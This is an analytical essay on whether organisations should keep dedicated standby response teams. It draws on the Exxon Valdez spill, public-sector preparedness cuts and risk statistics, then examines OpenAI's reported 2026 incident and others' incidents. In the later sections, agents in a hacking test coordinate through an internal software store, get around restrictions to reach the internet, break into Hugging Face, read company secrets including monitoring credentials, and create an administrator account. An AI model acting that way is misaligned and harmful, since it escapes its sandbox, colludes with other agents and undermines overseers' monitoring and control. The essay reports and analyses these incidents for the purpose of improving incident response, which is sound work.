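Skinner and Reilly, writing only weeks after the spill, say the barge arrived after about 12 hours, but they agree it took ten hours to load. The plan had assumed daylight and summer weather. Even so, the National Transportation Safety Board thought a loaded barge could have reached the ship within five hours that night.

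After the barge arrived, its crews had about four hours of daylight to use skimmers, machines that lift oil off the water. They collected 210 barrels and stopped at sunset because Alyeska had no tank barge to take any more oil. Over three days, the skimmers picked up about 1% of the spill. In its plan's scenario for a 200,000-barrel spill, Alyeska had estimated that crews would eventually recover about half of the oil at sea.

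### Was the missing crew to blame?

Alyeska gave up its dedicated responders and then failed badly when it needed them in 1989. Much of what went wrong that year had already gone wrong while it still had full-time responders, so the timing alone isn't enough to conclude that the change caused the failure.

In December 1977, Randy Bayliss, a state official, checked the terminal for the 170 items of equipment listed in Alyeska's plan and found that 137 were broken or missing. The terminal had been open for only a few months, and Alyeska was still paying its contractor for full-time staff. In a drill in June 1980, a large boom failed to inflate properly, as it had in two earlier drills, and a response boat wasn't powerful enough to tow some of the equipment. Woodle was probably right that workers with other jobs neglect maintenance, but a dedicated crew can't do much about missing equipment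 if managers won't pay to replace it.

Some of the most important decisions also came before the staffing changes. In 1977 the state wanted Alyeska to buy about 60,000 feet of boom, and the company refused to buy more than 11,000. Alyeska also refused to keep boom or boats in the sound. A Coast Guard officer proposed stationing two barges there, equipped with skimmers, boom, pumps and sleeping quarters. One would have been near Bligh Island, close to where the Exxon Valdez later ran aground. A crew living on that barge would have been much more useful than a crew of the same size 28 miles away in Valdez.

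The Exxon Valdez spill was also more than 100 times the size of the spill that Alyeska's plan treated as most likely. The company had designed the plan mainly for spills of 1,000 to 2,000 barrels, and it calculated that a 200,000-barrel spill would happen once in 241 years. Nelson told the commission that he was satisfied with the plan for the spills it was meant to handle. Paul O'Brien, who led the state's review of the plan, thought Alyeska could have dealt with the larger spill in stages, by sending everything it had and then calling in help, but that depends on the help arriving before the oil spreads.

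Most of the oil escaped too quickly for anyone in Valdez to stop it. Skinner and Reilly report that 5.8 million gallons were in the water by 3:30 a.m. and 10.1 million by 5:30 a.m., out of a total of about 10.8 million. If a barge had arrived in the five hours Alyeska promised, it would have reached the ship at about 5:30, when roughly 94% of the oil had already escaped.

The barge could still have started skimming ten hours sooner. At the first day's rate of about 50 barrels an hour, that would have recovered another 500 barrels, or 0.2% of the spill, and only if someone had found a place to store them. The National Transportation Safety Board likewise concluded that the delay made no material difference because the spill was so large, but that the same delay could have mattered a great deal in a smaller one.

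The commission was more optimistic in one passage, saying that with a good plan, well carried out, the oil might never have reached shore. This view has some merit, because calm weather kept most of the oil off the beaches until a storm on Sunday night, almost three days after the grounding. But to collect even half of the oil between 5:30 on Friday morning and that storm, crews would have had to skim about 2,000 barrels an hour, day and night, which is 40 times the rate they managed on the first day.

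No skimmers within reach could have done that. Skinner and Reilly found that once the oil had thickened, it clogged the hoses, and the skimmers worked at only about a tenth of their designed rate. Dispersants were no better, because the terminal had less than 4,000 gallons and the whole spill would have needed about 540,000. Elsewhere in its report, the commission calls cleanup an ineffective way to keep spilled oil off beaches, which fits the evidence better than its hope that the oil might have stayed offshore.

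Piper (1993) writes in *The Exxon Valdez Oil Spill*, the state's history of the response, that the industry's equipment was unavailable, performed poorly or was not up to the task. A dedicated crew might have fixed the first two problems but couldn't have fixed the third.

### What a dedicated crew could have changed

The empty barge is the clearest failure that a dedicated crew could have prevented. The crew would have had more than two months after the Thompson Pass spill in January to clean and reload the equipment and get the bow repaired. They would also have wanted more than one person who could work the crane. Shared duty had been good enough to handle the January spill, but afterward the workers went back to their usual jobs, and apparently nobody was assigned to prepare for the next spill.

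Even a dedicated crew would have needed some authority. If managers preferred to store the equipment all winter, someone on the crew would have needed to be able to overrule them, or at least complain without being fired.

The crew could also have arranged help from local fishermen. Fishermen from the nearby town of Cordova offered their boats on the first morning and had 75 ready by noon. Exxon, which was taking over the response from Alyeska, and the state did not agree on a plan with them until Monday night. The boats then laid boom that kept the oil away from three salmon hatcheries, which the commission describes as perhaps the first effective action against the slick. Protecting a few chosen places is much easier than collecting oil from the open sea. A crew could have used its quiet months to sign up the boats, train their owners and decide which places to protect first. This would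 probably have done more good than getting the barge to the reef by dawn.

Alyeska's crew would not have been in charge for long, however. Exxon formally took over at noon on 25 March, about 36 hours after the grounding. Alyeska's plan had no procedure for handing over to a shipping company, although Exxon had told the state in 1982 that it expected to manage any major spill from its own ships. Better-trained responders at Alyeska would not have changed the answer they got on the first morning, when an Alyeska manager asked by radio whether to put a boom around the tanker and an Exxon official on board said no.

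After its investigation, the National Transportation Safety Board sent Alyeska six recommendations, covering loaded barges, fireproof boom, dispersant equipment, guidance on when dispersants work, and the handover to shipping companies. The board did not recommend bringing back a dedicated crew. This is only weak evidence that it thought shared duty was good enough, because it also wanted at least two barges "maintained and ready for immediate deployment" and left Alyeska to decide who would maintain them.

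A dedicated crew would have made the most difference in a spill of perhaps a few thousand barrels out in the sound, beyond the booms at the dock but small enough for Alyeska's skimmers to handle. Ten hours could have made the difference in whether such a spill reached the shore. Woodle's letter had warned about medium spills as well as large ones, but the Exxon Valdez spill was too large to test his warning about medium ones.

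## Does a quiet record show that the team is not needed?

Alyeska's managers took a falling number of recorded spills as a sign that they needed fewer responders. Their count was probably wrong, but a manager with a perfect count can make a similar mistake. If serious incidents happen at random, once in 20 years on average, the chance of none in *t* years is e^(−*t*/20). The manager who cuts the response team and stays four more years therefore has an 82% chance of seeing none (the earlier figure of 81% treated each year as a separate 5% risk). Responders mostly limit the harm from incidents rather than prevent them, so her chance would be about the same if she kept the team. Four quiet years therefore can't show that she was right to cut it.

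Tankers had crossed Prince William Sound safely more than 8,700 times before the Exxon Valdez spill. Studies for the Alaska Oil Spill Commission later estimated that a catastrophic spill could be expected about once every 11,600 voyages, or once every 13 years. At that rate, the chance of 8,700 safe voyages in a row was 47%, so the record was unsurprising. Yet Skinner and Reilly, who ran the US Department of Transportation and the Environmental Protection Agency, told the president that the safe record had "lulled" Exxon, Alyeska and the state and federal governments.

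If Alyeska's estimate of one such spill in 241 years was right, the chance of 8,700 safe voyages was 96%, only about twice the 47% chance under the commission's estimate of one every 13 years. Someone who began by thinking the two estimates equally plausible should have ended up favouring Alyeska's by two to one, with a one-in-three chance that the commission's was right. The wreck was much stronger evidence. A spill on any given voyage was more than 18 times as likely under the commission's estimate, so a single grounding would have shifted the odds to about nine to one against Alyeska's.

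This arithmetic works only if every voyage was equally risky. The commission found that ships were supposed to slow down for ice, but that shippers stopped following the original rules after the first two years and the Coast Guard stopped enforcing them. Safe crossings at low speed in 1978 are therefore poor evidence about the risk of faster crossings in 1989. AI developers have a similar problem whenever they replace a model, because their record of quiet years comes from the old model.

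### What zero incidents can establish

Surgeons face the same question when a new operation has had no serious complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend the rule of three. If something hasn't happened in *n* cases, its probability could still be as high as 3 ÷ *n*. This upper limit is the probability *p* at which *n* cases would pass without the event only 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05 gives a *p* of about 3 ÷ *n* when *n* is above 30.

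For the Valdez tankers, the limit is one catastrophe in 2,900 voyages, or about one every three and a quarter years. The rule also works with years instead of voyages if incidents happen at a constant rate. After four quiet years, a company can rule out only rates higher than three incidents in four years. The company would need 333 quiet years to establish from its own record that incidents are rarer than once in 111 years, the break-even point for the hypothetical team of 15.

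Advocates of the team can also misuse the rule, because 3 ÷ *n* is an upper limit, not a best guess. Judged by that limit, a company with four quiet years would look five times as dangerous as one with 20, only because it is younger. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that such comparisons can mislead, and that combining several of these limits compounds the pessimism. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that it is better "to be candid than conservative", which means starting with an honest estimate based on all the available information and revising it as the record grows.

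Suppose the manager starts with a guess of one incident in 20 years and gives it as much weight as a real 20-year record containing one incident. After four years without an incident, the manager's estimate falls to one incident in 24 years.

| Quiet years | Chance of this if incidents happen once in 20 years | Highest rate the rule of three allows | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82% | once in 1.3 years | once in 24 years |
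| 10 | 61% | once in 3.3 years | once in 30 years |
| 20 | 37% | once in 6.7 years | once in 40 years |
| 91 | 1% | once in 30 years | once in 111 years |

After four quiet years, the team's expected benefit falls from $50 million a year to about $42 million, still far more than its $9 million cost. Cutting the team would make sense only after 91 quiet years.

The result depends on how much weight she gives the first guess. If she gives it only a tenth as much, four quiet years lower the estimate to once in 60 years, and after a little over nine quiet years the team no longer pays for itself. Someone who wants to cut the team can therefore reasonably argue that the first guess rested on little evidence. An advocate for the team needs evidence from outside the company's own record to answer that argument.

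### Three public cuts

In 2006, California bought three 200-bed mobile hospitals to prepare for pandemic flu and earthquakes. Each had a surgery ward, intensive care and X-ray equipment, and could be ready to treat patients within 72 hours, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Failure to Prepare is Endemic* (2020). The state also planned for 50 million N95 masks, 2,400 portable ventilators and kits for 21,000 extra beds. The supplies cost $166.5 million, according to ABC7 News, and upkeep cost $5.8 million a year, including $1.7 million for the hospitals.

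California had no catastrophe that required the mobile hospitals in the next few years, according to California Healthline's *State Officials Seek Ways To Cut Costs Associated With Mobile Hospitals*. In 2011, Governor Jerry Brown faced a $26 billion deficit and proposed ending the hospitals' upkeep, which would save about 1/4,500 of that amount. Lawmakers considered selling equipment on eBay, according to California Healthline's *State Mulls Donating, Selling Reserve Medical Equipment*. Howard Backer, who ran the state's emergency medical agency, compared the hospitals to an insurance policy. Legislators from both parties had already agreed to the cut when a Los Angeles Times opinion article that June, *Save California's 'hospitals in a box'*, warned that without maintenance the hospitals would be "as good as useless", because staff would have to recalibrate the instruments and update the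 medicines during a disaster.

The missing ventilators probably mattered less than one might expect when COVID-19 arrived in 2020. Hospitals had raised their own stock from 7,587 to 11,036 in a few weeks, and Governor Gavin Newsom lent 500 state ventilators to the national stockpile, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California has enough ventilators for now, Newsom says* (2020). California wasn't short overall that April, but some places were. Riverside County had asked for 500 ventilators on 29 March without success, ABC News (2020) reported, and leaders in Santa Clara County were offering $1,000 for each used one.

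The mobile hospitals wouldn't have made much difference that spring either. Two of them were still in storage, and officials hadn't decided whether to use them. The Associated Press found that California was paying 233 people to staff an emergency hospital in an arena, though the hospital had no patients. But hospitals did use the old tents during the pandemic, and some nearly doubled their emergency departments' space at times, according to ASPR TRACIE, a federal information service for health emergencies. This suggests the equipment kept some value after the state stopped paying to keep it ready.

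The best evidence that the cut did harm is the shortage of masks in March 2020, when many hospitals were rationing them. Researchers at Berkeley estimated that a 90-day stockpile of protective equipment could have prevented nearly 21,000 infections among essential workers and dozens of deaths, according to Capital & Main's *Pandemic Nation* (2020). But the masks from 2006 would have needed replacing before 2020. At an illustrative price of 50 cents each, replacing 50 million masks once would cost $25 million, more than four years of the whole upkeep budget. So keeping usable masks would have cost more than the $5.8 million a year that the state saved. The deficit explains the decision in 2011, but not why California didn't restore the stockpile when its revenues recovered in the quiet years that followed, a question raised in a commentary from the Hoover Institution, a conservative-leaning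 research centre.

California had also lost people who could respond. The Los Angeles Times' *Officials long warned funding cuts would leave California vulnerable to pandemic* (2020) reports that annual federal preparedness money for the state and nearly all its counties fell from $81 million in 2010 to $65 million in 2019. Riverside County's health director said this had left her with fewer trained staff to investigate cases and trace contacts. During the 2009 flu pandemic, many of the health workers who responded in Sacramento County had just received layoff notices. Cutting a response team is more like losing these workers than losing stored equipment, and staff losses are harder to reverse in a crisis. The state approved $1 billion in emergency money within days, but it couldn't train experienced epidemiologists that quickly.

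Healthbeat's *As California taps pandemic stockpile for bird flu, officials keep close eye* (2024) describes how, by 2024, California was fighting bird flu in dairy herds while trying to keep enough supplies for the first wave of a pandemic without straining its budget. The governor's office said the state was far better prepared than in 2020, but the argument over cost had started again.

The second case concerns a White House office that coordinated other agencies rather than treating patients or tracing infections itself. The Obama administration created a directorate for global health security and biodefence after the West African Ebola epidemic. In May 2018 the national security adviser, John Bolton, reorganised his staff, and the directorate ceased to exist as a separate unit. Beth Cameron, who had led it, wrote in The Washington Post in March 2020 that the White House had dissolved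 it. Tim Morrison, who later led its successor, replied that it had merged with units working on arms control and weapons of mass destruction, and that the National Security Council staff had become bloated. Both accounts can be true. The stated aim was a leaner organisation, and any saving in salaries would have been tiny relative to the federal budget.

A separate directorate might have pushed harder for wider testing in February 2020, when faulty test kits set the country back by weeks. But its staff could not have made test kits themselves, and other White House officials were already worried in January. President Biden restored the directorate in January 2021 with Cameron in charge, and more Americans died of COVID-19 that year than in 2020. That is no reason to blame the restored office, since the virus was already widespread. Similarly, the order of events is not enough evidence to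 blame the 2018 merger for the deaths in 2020.

Britain's emergency towing vessels were more like a standby team, because their crews waited for ships in trouble. The government stationed four around the coast in the years after the tanker Braer was wrecked on Shetland in 1993. In the 2010 spending review it decided to stop paying for them from September 2011, saving £32.5 million over four years. Ministers argued that salvage should be a commercial matter between shipowners and salvage companies. They soon partly reversed the decision and kept one vessel in Orkney.

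In August 2016, the drilling rig Transocean Winner broke loose from its tug in a storm and ran aground on the Isle of Lewis. The government had once kept four vessels on standby, including one at Stornoway on the same island, but only one remained, and it had to come from Orkney and arrived too late. A crew at Stornoway would have had a better chance of catching the rig, though one tug had already failed to hold it in the storm. Some diesel leaked, but there was no major spill.

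There was also no tanker spill on the scale of the Braer in British waters in the ten years after the cut, but that does not show the cut was justified. Britain had three such disasters between 1967 and 2011, about one every 15 years. At that rate, there was about an even chance of ten years without one, with or without the towing vessels.

### Why relief wins more votes than preparation

A politician can gain from cutting preparedness even when the cut is bad policy. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, tested whether American voters reward presidents for preparing for disasters or for paying out afterwards. They combined the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with data on federal spending and disaster damage in more than 3,000 counties. They followed each county over time and adjusted for nationwide changes, so that a county's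 usual politics or a popular president wouldn't distort the result.

When a county's relief payments over the three years before an election rose from $1 to $10 per person, the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points there. By this estimate, an extra vote cost about $27,000 in relief. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on votes, even when a project started and finished within one presidential term. From 1985 to 2004, the federal government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief, almost 16 times the $195 million a year it spent on preparedness.

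Healy and Malhotra also estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage over the next four-year election cycle and about $15 in the long run. Their margin of error implies a range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the first figure. Both figures are averages over past projects, so the next dollar might not prevent as much damage.

The $15 is also a poor estimate of the value of waiting responders because it covers projects such as flood control and beach protection as well as training for emergency crews. When Healy and Malhotra separately analyzed spending meant to improve the response, their results suggested that the other projects had produced the savings. That could be because responders prevent little damage, but the study measured only harm to property and crops, so it would have missed any lives that better-trained crews saved.

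Voters rewarded only relief that went directly to individuals, such as payments to farmers for lost crops. Money for shared purposes such as clearing debris won no votes, even though it was also spent after a disaster. Voters may therefore be indifferent to public goods in general, not just to preparedness. A company's managers don't stand for election, but they may face similar incentives if their board praises a dramatic recovery and never asks to see the results of drills.

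### Cuts that nobody remembers

People still discuss the cuts in California and at the White House because a pandemic followed. This distorts the evidence. Suppose 100 organisations cut their response teams and another 100 keep theirs, and each organisation has a serious incident once in 20 years on average. Within four years, about 18 organisations in each group will have had one. Journalists will write about the 18 that cut their teams and had an incident. They will probably ignore the 82 that cut their teams and had none, and pay less attention to staffing at the 18 that kept their teams and had one. A fair test would compare how much harm the two groups of 18 suffered.

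A team that stops a small incident from growing may also leave nothing for journalists to investigate, so people who judge by famous cases can underestimate a team's value as well as overestimate it.

Fire services provide a better test than famous disasters, because fires are common and brigades record when each engine arrives. London closed ten of its fire stations in January 2014 to save money. Benjamin Taylor, a statistician, modelled the short-term effect of the closures on response times to house fires. He found possible cause for concern around eight of the ten closed stations, even though average arrival times across the city stayed within the brigade's six-minute target. This is evidence that the closures slowed responses locally. It doesn't show that more people died, but deaths in house fires are rare enough that a small increase around ten stations would be hard to detect.

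The brigade did have a reason to shrink. Sir Ken Knight, the British government's former chief fire adviser, reported in 2013 that English fire services attended 40% fewer incidents than a decade earlier, while employing about as many firefighters. This fall in demand is much better evidence for cutting staff than a quiet record at an AI developer. Members of the public report most fires, so the count doesn't drop just because a brigade has fewer staff to notice them. Luck can easily explain a drop from one incident to none, but not a 40% drop across hundreds of thousands.

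Even so, a fire brigade with half as many fires may need fewer engines at each station but still need nearly all its stations, because the drive to each fire is no shorter. An AI developer likewise needs five people to staff each round-the-clock seat, whether it handles one incident a year or 50. A fall in incidents is a good reason to cut the extra staff kept for simultaneous incidents, but a weaker reason to leave the first seat empty.

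### Better evidence than a quiet record

A company that wants to know whether it still needs a team should count events that happen more often than disasters. Suppose near misses, in which a model does something unauthorised but causes no serious harm, happen four times a year, and one in 80 events of this kind turns into a serious incident. Serious incidents then happen about once in 20 years, so four years without one would not be surprising. Over the same four years, though, the company should expect about 16 near misses. If the rate had not changed, the chance of seeing four or fewer would be about one in 2,500, so a count that low means the risk has probably fallen.

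To compare the number of near misses from year to year, the company has to look equally hard for them every year. It could ask people outside the response team to inspect the same number of randomly chosen logs each quarter, so that cutting responders wouldn't automatically lower the count. It would also have to check whether near misses were becoming more dangerous, since a more capable model could cause fewer of them and still do more harm.

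Near misses help a company estimate how often it will need responders, but not how much good they will do. Skinner and Reilly wanted regular, realistic exercises that tested the whole response system, and these are more informative when they are unannounced. If a company pages its responders without warning every month for three years and they answer in time all 36 times, the rule of three puts their failure rate below about 8%, with 95% confidence. After only ten successes, the failure rate could still be as high as 26%.

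The company could run the same drills with engineers on shared duty. If they answer as reliably as the dedicated team and contain the practice incident as quickly, that is a much better reason to close the team than a quiet year. If they take four hours longer, managers can at least estimate how much damage a real incident could do in that time.

Other organisations' records can help show how often incidents happen. Ten similar companies accumulate 40 company-years of experience in four years. If each has an incident once in 20 years on average, the chance that none of them has one in that time is only 14%, compared with 82% for a single company. Airlines accumulate experience even faster. The Alaska commission counted about 17,000 airline departures a day in the United States, so American aviation completed more trips in a day than the Valdez tankers had in nearly 12 years.

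Pooling records works less well when companies hide incidents, use different safeguards or share a flaw that could affect them all at once. The combined rate should be adjusted for these problems, not ignored. An AI developer that had no incidents in 2026 should still take account of those that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, unless it can explain what it does differently.

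## What AI developers have cut, and how fast they responded in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed enough about their 2026 incidents to show roughly how ready they were. Reporters covering the incidents often mentioned the safety teams OpenAI had closed, and it is natural to suspect a connection. The table lists those closures and a reorganisation at xAI.

| Team | Date | Main work | Size | Reason given | Where the staff went |
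|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment, OpenAI | May 2024 | Research on controlling systems smarter than people | Headcount unclear; OpenAI promised it 20% of its computing power | To build the work more deeply into research | Other research teams; both leaders resigned |
| AGI Readiness, OpenAI | October 2024 | Advice on whether OpenAI and the world were ready for far more capable AI | Unclear | Its leader left to work independently | Other teams |
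| Mission Alignment, OpenAI | February 2026 | Explaining the company's mission to staff and the public | Six or seven people | Routine reorganisation | Other teams; its leader became chief futurist |
| Preparedness, OpenAI (disputed) | End of July 2026 | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | Unclear | "Streamlining" | Senior staff in other teams took over its subjects |
| Safety staff, xAI | February 2026 | Safety of the company's models | Unclear | To "improve speed of execution" across the company | Unclear |

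None of the four OpenAI teams existed mainly to respond to emergencies, though Preparedness came closest. According to Infobae's *OpenAI elimina el equipo dedicado a analizar los riesgos* (2026), OpenAI created it in October 2023 to study dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and models that copy themselves, and it helped write the rules for monitoring models. At xAI, Elon Musk gave speed as his reason for reorganising the whole company, so it isn't clear that he closed any safety team, let alone one that handled emergencies.

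### Were the closures a way to save money?

OpenAI's Superalignment team offers the best evidence of a lack of resources. Jan Leike, who led it with Ilya Sutskever, wrote after resigning that his team had been "struggling for compute". Salib (2024), in *OpenAI No Longer Takes Safety Seriously*, concluded that the company had stopped taking catastrophic risk seriously. He rejected the possibility that the team had become obsolete, because both leaders could easily have had prestigious jobs at OpenAI making models more capable. Two members of the company's governance staff, Daniel Kokotajlo and Cullen O'Keefe, had also quit in the preceding months.

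This is a reasonable argument that the people who left were sincere. It is weaker evidence of cost-cutting, because computing power withheld from one research team usually goes to another team or to a product. Salib also says OpenAI dissolved the team almost as soon as its two leaders left, which suggests that its survival depended more on them than on a budget.

Money is a more plausible motive for the change to Preparedness, because the streamlining that the Financial Times reported came before a planned share offering. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had told staff to drop "side quests" and concentrate on ChatGPT. Dent describes the change as "staff cuts", but TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) reports that nobody appears to have lost a job. If so, OpenAI saved little or nothing on salaries, and "streamlining" probably meant simpler reporting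 lines.

OpenAI denies disbanding the team, but as TNW points out, nobody disputes that senior staff in separate teams now handle its subjects. The disagreement is partly about whether a team still exists after its work has been divided this way. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

So none of these five cases is a documented example of an AI developer cutting emergency responders to save money. But these are only the cases that reporters noticed. A company can let its on-call rota shrink by not replacing people who resign, and nobody outside would hear about it.

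The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from 11 to 13 July, and on 19 July OpenAI began shutting down the tests responsible. If OpenAI broke up Preparedness at the end of July, the change can't have slowed that response, though it could affect the next one. In early August, OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's hacking ability had reached a level the company calls critical. TNW notes that the Preparedness rules were meant to produce this judgement, so at least some of the function survived.

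OpenAI's leadership changed closer to the incident. On 11 July, the day the agents got into Hugging Face, Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* that one executive would take charge of both research and safety. The departing head of safety was Johannes Heidecke. The company's ethics lead, Chloé Bakalar, and its chief futurist, Josh Achiam, have also left. These departures may be part of wider turnover, since TNW cites a count of 12 executives who had left OpenAI by August, many of them from the business side. Still, the executive in charge of both research and safety can now halt a run without negotiating with a colleague, but also has to answer for the delay to the research schedule.

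### The warnings before the break-in

OpenAI had several chances to act before its agents reached Hugging Face. The agents began leaving each other messages in an internal software store on 12 May, and by 26 May they had used the store to reach the internet. Metz and Stone concluded in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that the company had known since late May that its models were getting out, but the team that noticed doesn't seem to have told the people in charge of incident response.

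On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert about unusual scanning inside the research network. OpenAI's technical report describes the response in only three sentences. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and found that the agents were using the software store as a message board and as a way to reach other machines. The on-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the test.

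So someone was on call on a Saturday, answered the alert and understood much of the situation. OpenAI doesn't explain the advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym asks models to find and exploit software weaknesses, so scanning a network may have looked like part of the agent's task. A responder who knew the model's training might have been more worried that agents on separate tasks were communicating with each other. It is also unclear who would have decided if the on-call staff had advised the opposite.

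The agents continued for another week, until their traffic crashed the software store late on 4 July. Staff opened a security incident the next day, a Sunday, and found that the agents had held administrator access for almost nine days. They took the store offline and had a rebuilt version running less than five and a half hours after opening the incident. On 6 July, they reported the flaw to JFrog, the company that makes the software.

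But the leaders of this response did not know about the message board, even though on-call staff had identified it eight days earlier. They fixed a security flaw without realising that agents had learned to work together to get around restrictions. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. Agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July, 47 hours after the rebuilt store came online.

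IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) collects reactions from outside security advisers. One of them, Jake Williams, calls it "nothing short of negligence" that OpenAI did not add monitoring once it knew its agents were exploiting the store. His criticism is fair for the days after 5 July, when OpenAI restarted the tests without watching the agents' reasoning, even though it knew they had taken over an important internal system. Williams was judging in hindsight from OpenAI's published account, however, and OpenAI did remove shared credentials and block the routes it knew about.

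OpenAI has acknowledged some of this, though not quite consistently. It writes in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a post published the same day it writes that they "should have". OpenAI also writes in the post that weaknesses in how it escalated early warnings contributed to the incident.

### How long each step took in July

The agents first extracted secrets from one of Hugging Face's servers at 04:38 on 11 July. The next table measures OpenAI's response either from that time or from OpenAI's own first alert, at 12:03 on 19 July.

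| Interval | Length |
|---|---|
| First secrets extracted to OpenAI's alert | 8 days 7 hours |
| OpenAI's alert to staff starting to stop the tests | 5 hours 34 minutes |
| First secrets extracted to OpenAI telling Hugging Face | about 9 days |
| OpenAI's alert to public disclosure | 2 days |
| OpenAI's alert to a halt in all work on the main model | 6 days |
| OpenAI's alert to the shutdown of a copy it had missed | 10 days |

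Detection took about 97% of the 205 hours between the first theft and when staff began stopping the tests. If 15 responders had been at their desks on 19 July and had acted instantly, they would have saved five and a half hours. This would not have helped Hugging Face, because the agents' recorded activity in its systems had ended six days earlier.

Those hours mattered to OpenAI, though. While staff investigated, the agents read 956 secrets stored in the company's cloud systems, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. They also gained control of a machine outside their container and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted about eight hours later. Under OpenAI's new half-hour rule for severe pages, and allowing another half-hour for the page to go out, staff would have stopped the tests by 13:03, before the agents started reading the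 secrets at 14:43.

The alert arrived at 5:03 a.m. on a Sunday in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters, and staff began stopping the tests at 10:37 a.m. The company doesn't say how many responders were awake or where they were. They may have spent the morning working out what the alert meant, or some of the people they needed may have been asleep, and these two problems would call for different remedies.

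All three alerts that OpenAI's responders investigated, on 27 June, 5 July and 19 July, came on a weekend, and so did most of the break-in at Hugging Face. If alerts were equally likely on every day of the week, the chance of all three falling on a weekend would be only about 2%. Three alerts is a small sample, but developers shouldn't plan their cover as if incidents will happen during office hours.

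Stopping the tests was only the first step in containment. By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down all work that used the main model's family, and two days later OpenAI stopped all training and use of the model. On 29 July, it found another copy from the same family still running. A company can't contain a model until it knows where every copy is, and responders could keep a list of those copies up to date between incidents.

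### Who found out, and when

Hugging Face noticed the break-in before OpenAI did. In its announcement on Thursday 16 July, Hugging Face wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which was at most about five days after the first theft. It had also reported the incident to the police. When OpenAI (2026) first disclosed its role, it said that Hugging Face's staff and software had already stopped the activity on their own systems.

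On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the break-in had exposed any of OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI found out that its own agents were responsible. Meanwhile, Hugging Face was trying to identify the attacker and could not tell which model was involved. An earlier call from OpenAI would not have prevented the theft, but it would have saved Hugging Face's investigators some of that work.

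OpenAI told JFrog about a software flaw within a day but took nine days to tell Hugging Face about the break-in. The difference was mostly due to what OpenAI knew at the time, since it contacted Hugging Face the day it found the stolen credentials. Security teams are also well practised at reporting bugs to suppliers but have much less experience telling an outside organisation that their own company's model has broken into its systems. By 28 July, OpenAI had identified four accounts on other services that the agents had used during the incident, plus a few from other tests, and was still notifying the owners.

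Anthropic took roughly three months to detect the earliest of the three break-ins it disclosed on 30 July. It began looking only after OpenAI's announcement on 21 July, and found and disclosed all three within nine days. Axios reported in August that Meta had also said its models hacked real systems during testing.

Another 2026 incident involved access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June. The government heard about it on 10 September, 84 days later. The dates don't show how much of the delay came from failing to notice the access and how much from failing to report it. The difference matters because a reporting deadline that starts on discovery doesn't apply to an incident nobody has discovered.

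### Who has checked OpenAI's account

Most of the timings for July come from OpenAI. CrowdStrike helped validate the main findings, but it was assisting OpenAI's outside lawyers at the time. Hugging Face's investigation independently supports the connection between the two incidents, because it had also found the name of OpenAI's software store.

The independent review of the agents' behaviour is of limited help on staffing. METR (2026) says that two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days in total at OpenAI and concentrated on 7 to 13 July. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI had asked them to examine only that week. Redwood Research's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives a longer period, starting on 26 June.

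Either way, the period ends six days before OpenAI's responders received their July alert. The late-May sighting also falls outside both periods. The reviewers were there to explain why the agents acted as they did, so they did not assess how well OpenAI responded. Outsiders have therefore had little chance to check the two episodes most useful for judging OpenAI's readiness, the decision on 27 June and the morning of 19 July.

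TNW reported that Democrats in the US House of Representatives wrote to both OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents, and that a British regulator said it was monitoring the problem. A committee of the OpenAI foundation's board oversaw OpenAI's review. Requests for an explanation don't by themselves establish what happened. To learn about standby capacity, investigators would have to ask for the duty roster for 27 June, the instructions the on-call staff were following and the names of everyone they told.

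### The surge afterwards

Once OpenAI understood what had happened, it assigned many people to the response. The company says teams from across the business took part and reported regularly to its executives. It later moved more staff to security, safety and alignment. Anthropic lent 150 product engineers to security work.

The numbers are large compared with any plausible standby team. At the $600,000 a year per person assumed earlier, 150 engineers cost about $1.7 million a week, so in a little over five weeks they cost as much as the hypothetical team of 15 does in a year. This is another sign that a large developer can afford responders, though it isn't a fair comparison of value, since the engineers are presumably making systems harder to break into rather than waiting for an alert.

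OpenAI also paused some of its most important work, reinforcement learning (training in which models learn from rewards) on the latest models it intended to release. In late August, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, and Axios reported that the company was delaying the release of its next model, Astra. The delay was partly due to the incident and partly due to OpenAI's worries about what Astra could do. OpenAI says its response to the incident came at "significant cost and delays to frontier research".

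The pause and the surge probably helped each other. Engineers who can't run their planned training are free to work on security, so a company that stops its main work can find hundreds of capable people within days. Surge capacity has a real advantage here, since a standing team of 15 could not have rebuilt OpenAI's research network by itself, but none of those engineers were any help at 5 a.m. on 19 July.

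### Too few people, poor monitoring or unclear authority?

The table compares these explanations by when OpenAI could have stopped the activity if one thing had gone differently. It shows each date relative to the first theft from Hugging Face on 11 July.

| Change | Possible date of stopping | Compared with the first theft |
|---|---|---|
| The team that saw the message board alerts the response leaders | about 26 May | 46 days before |
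| On-call staff advise stopping the test | 27 June | 14 days before |
| Leaders keep the tests closed after the outage | 7 July | 4 days before |
| OpenAI's newer monitoring covers the tests | by 10 July | more than a day before |
| Staff stop the tests as soon as the July alert arrives | 19 July | 8 days after |

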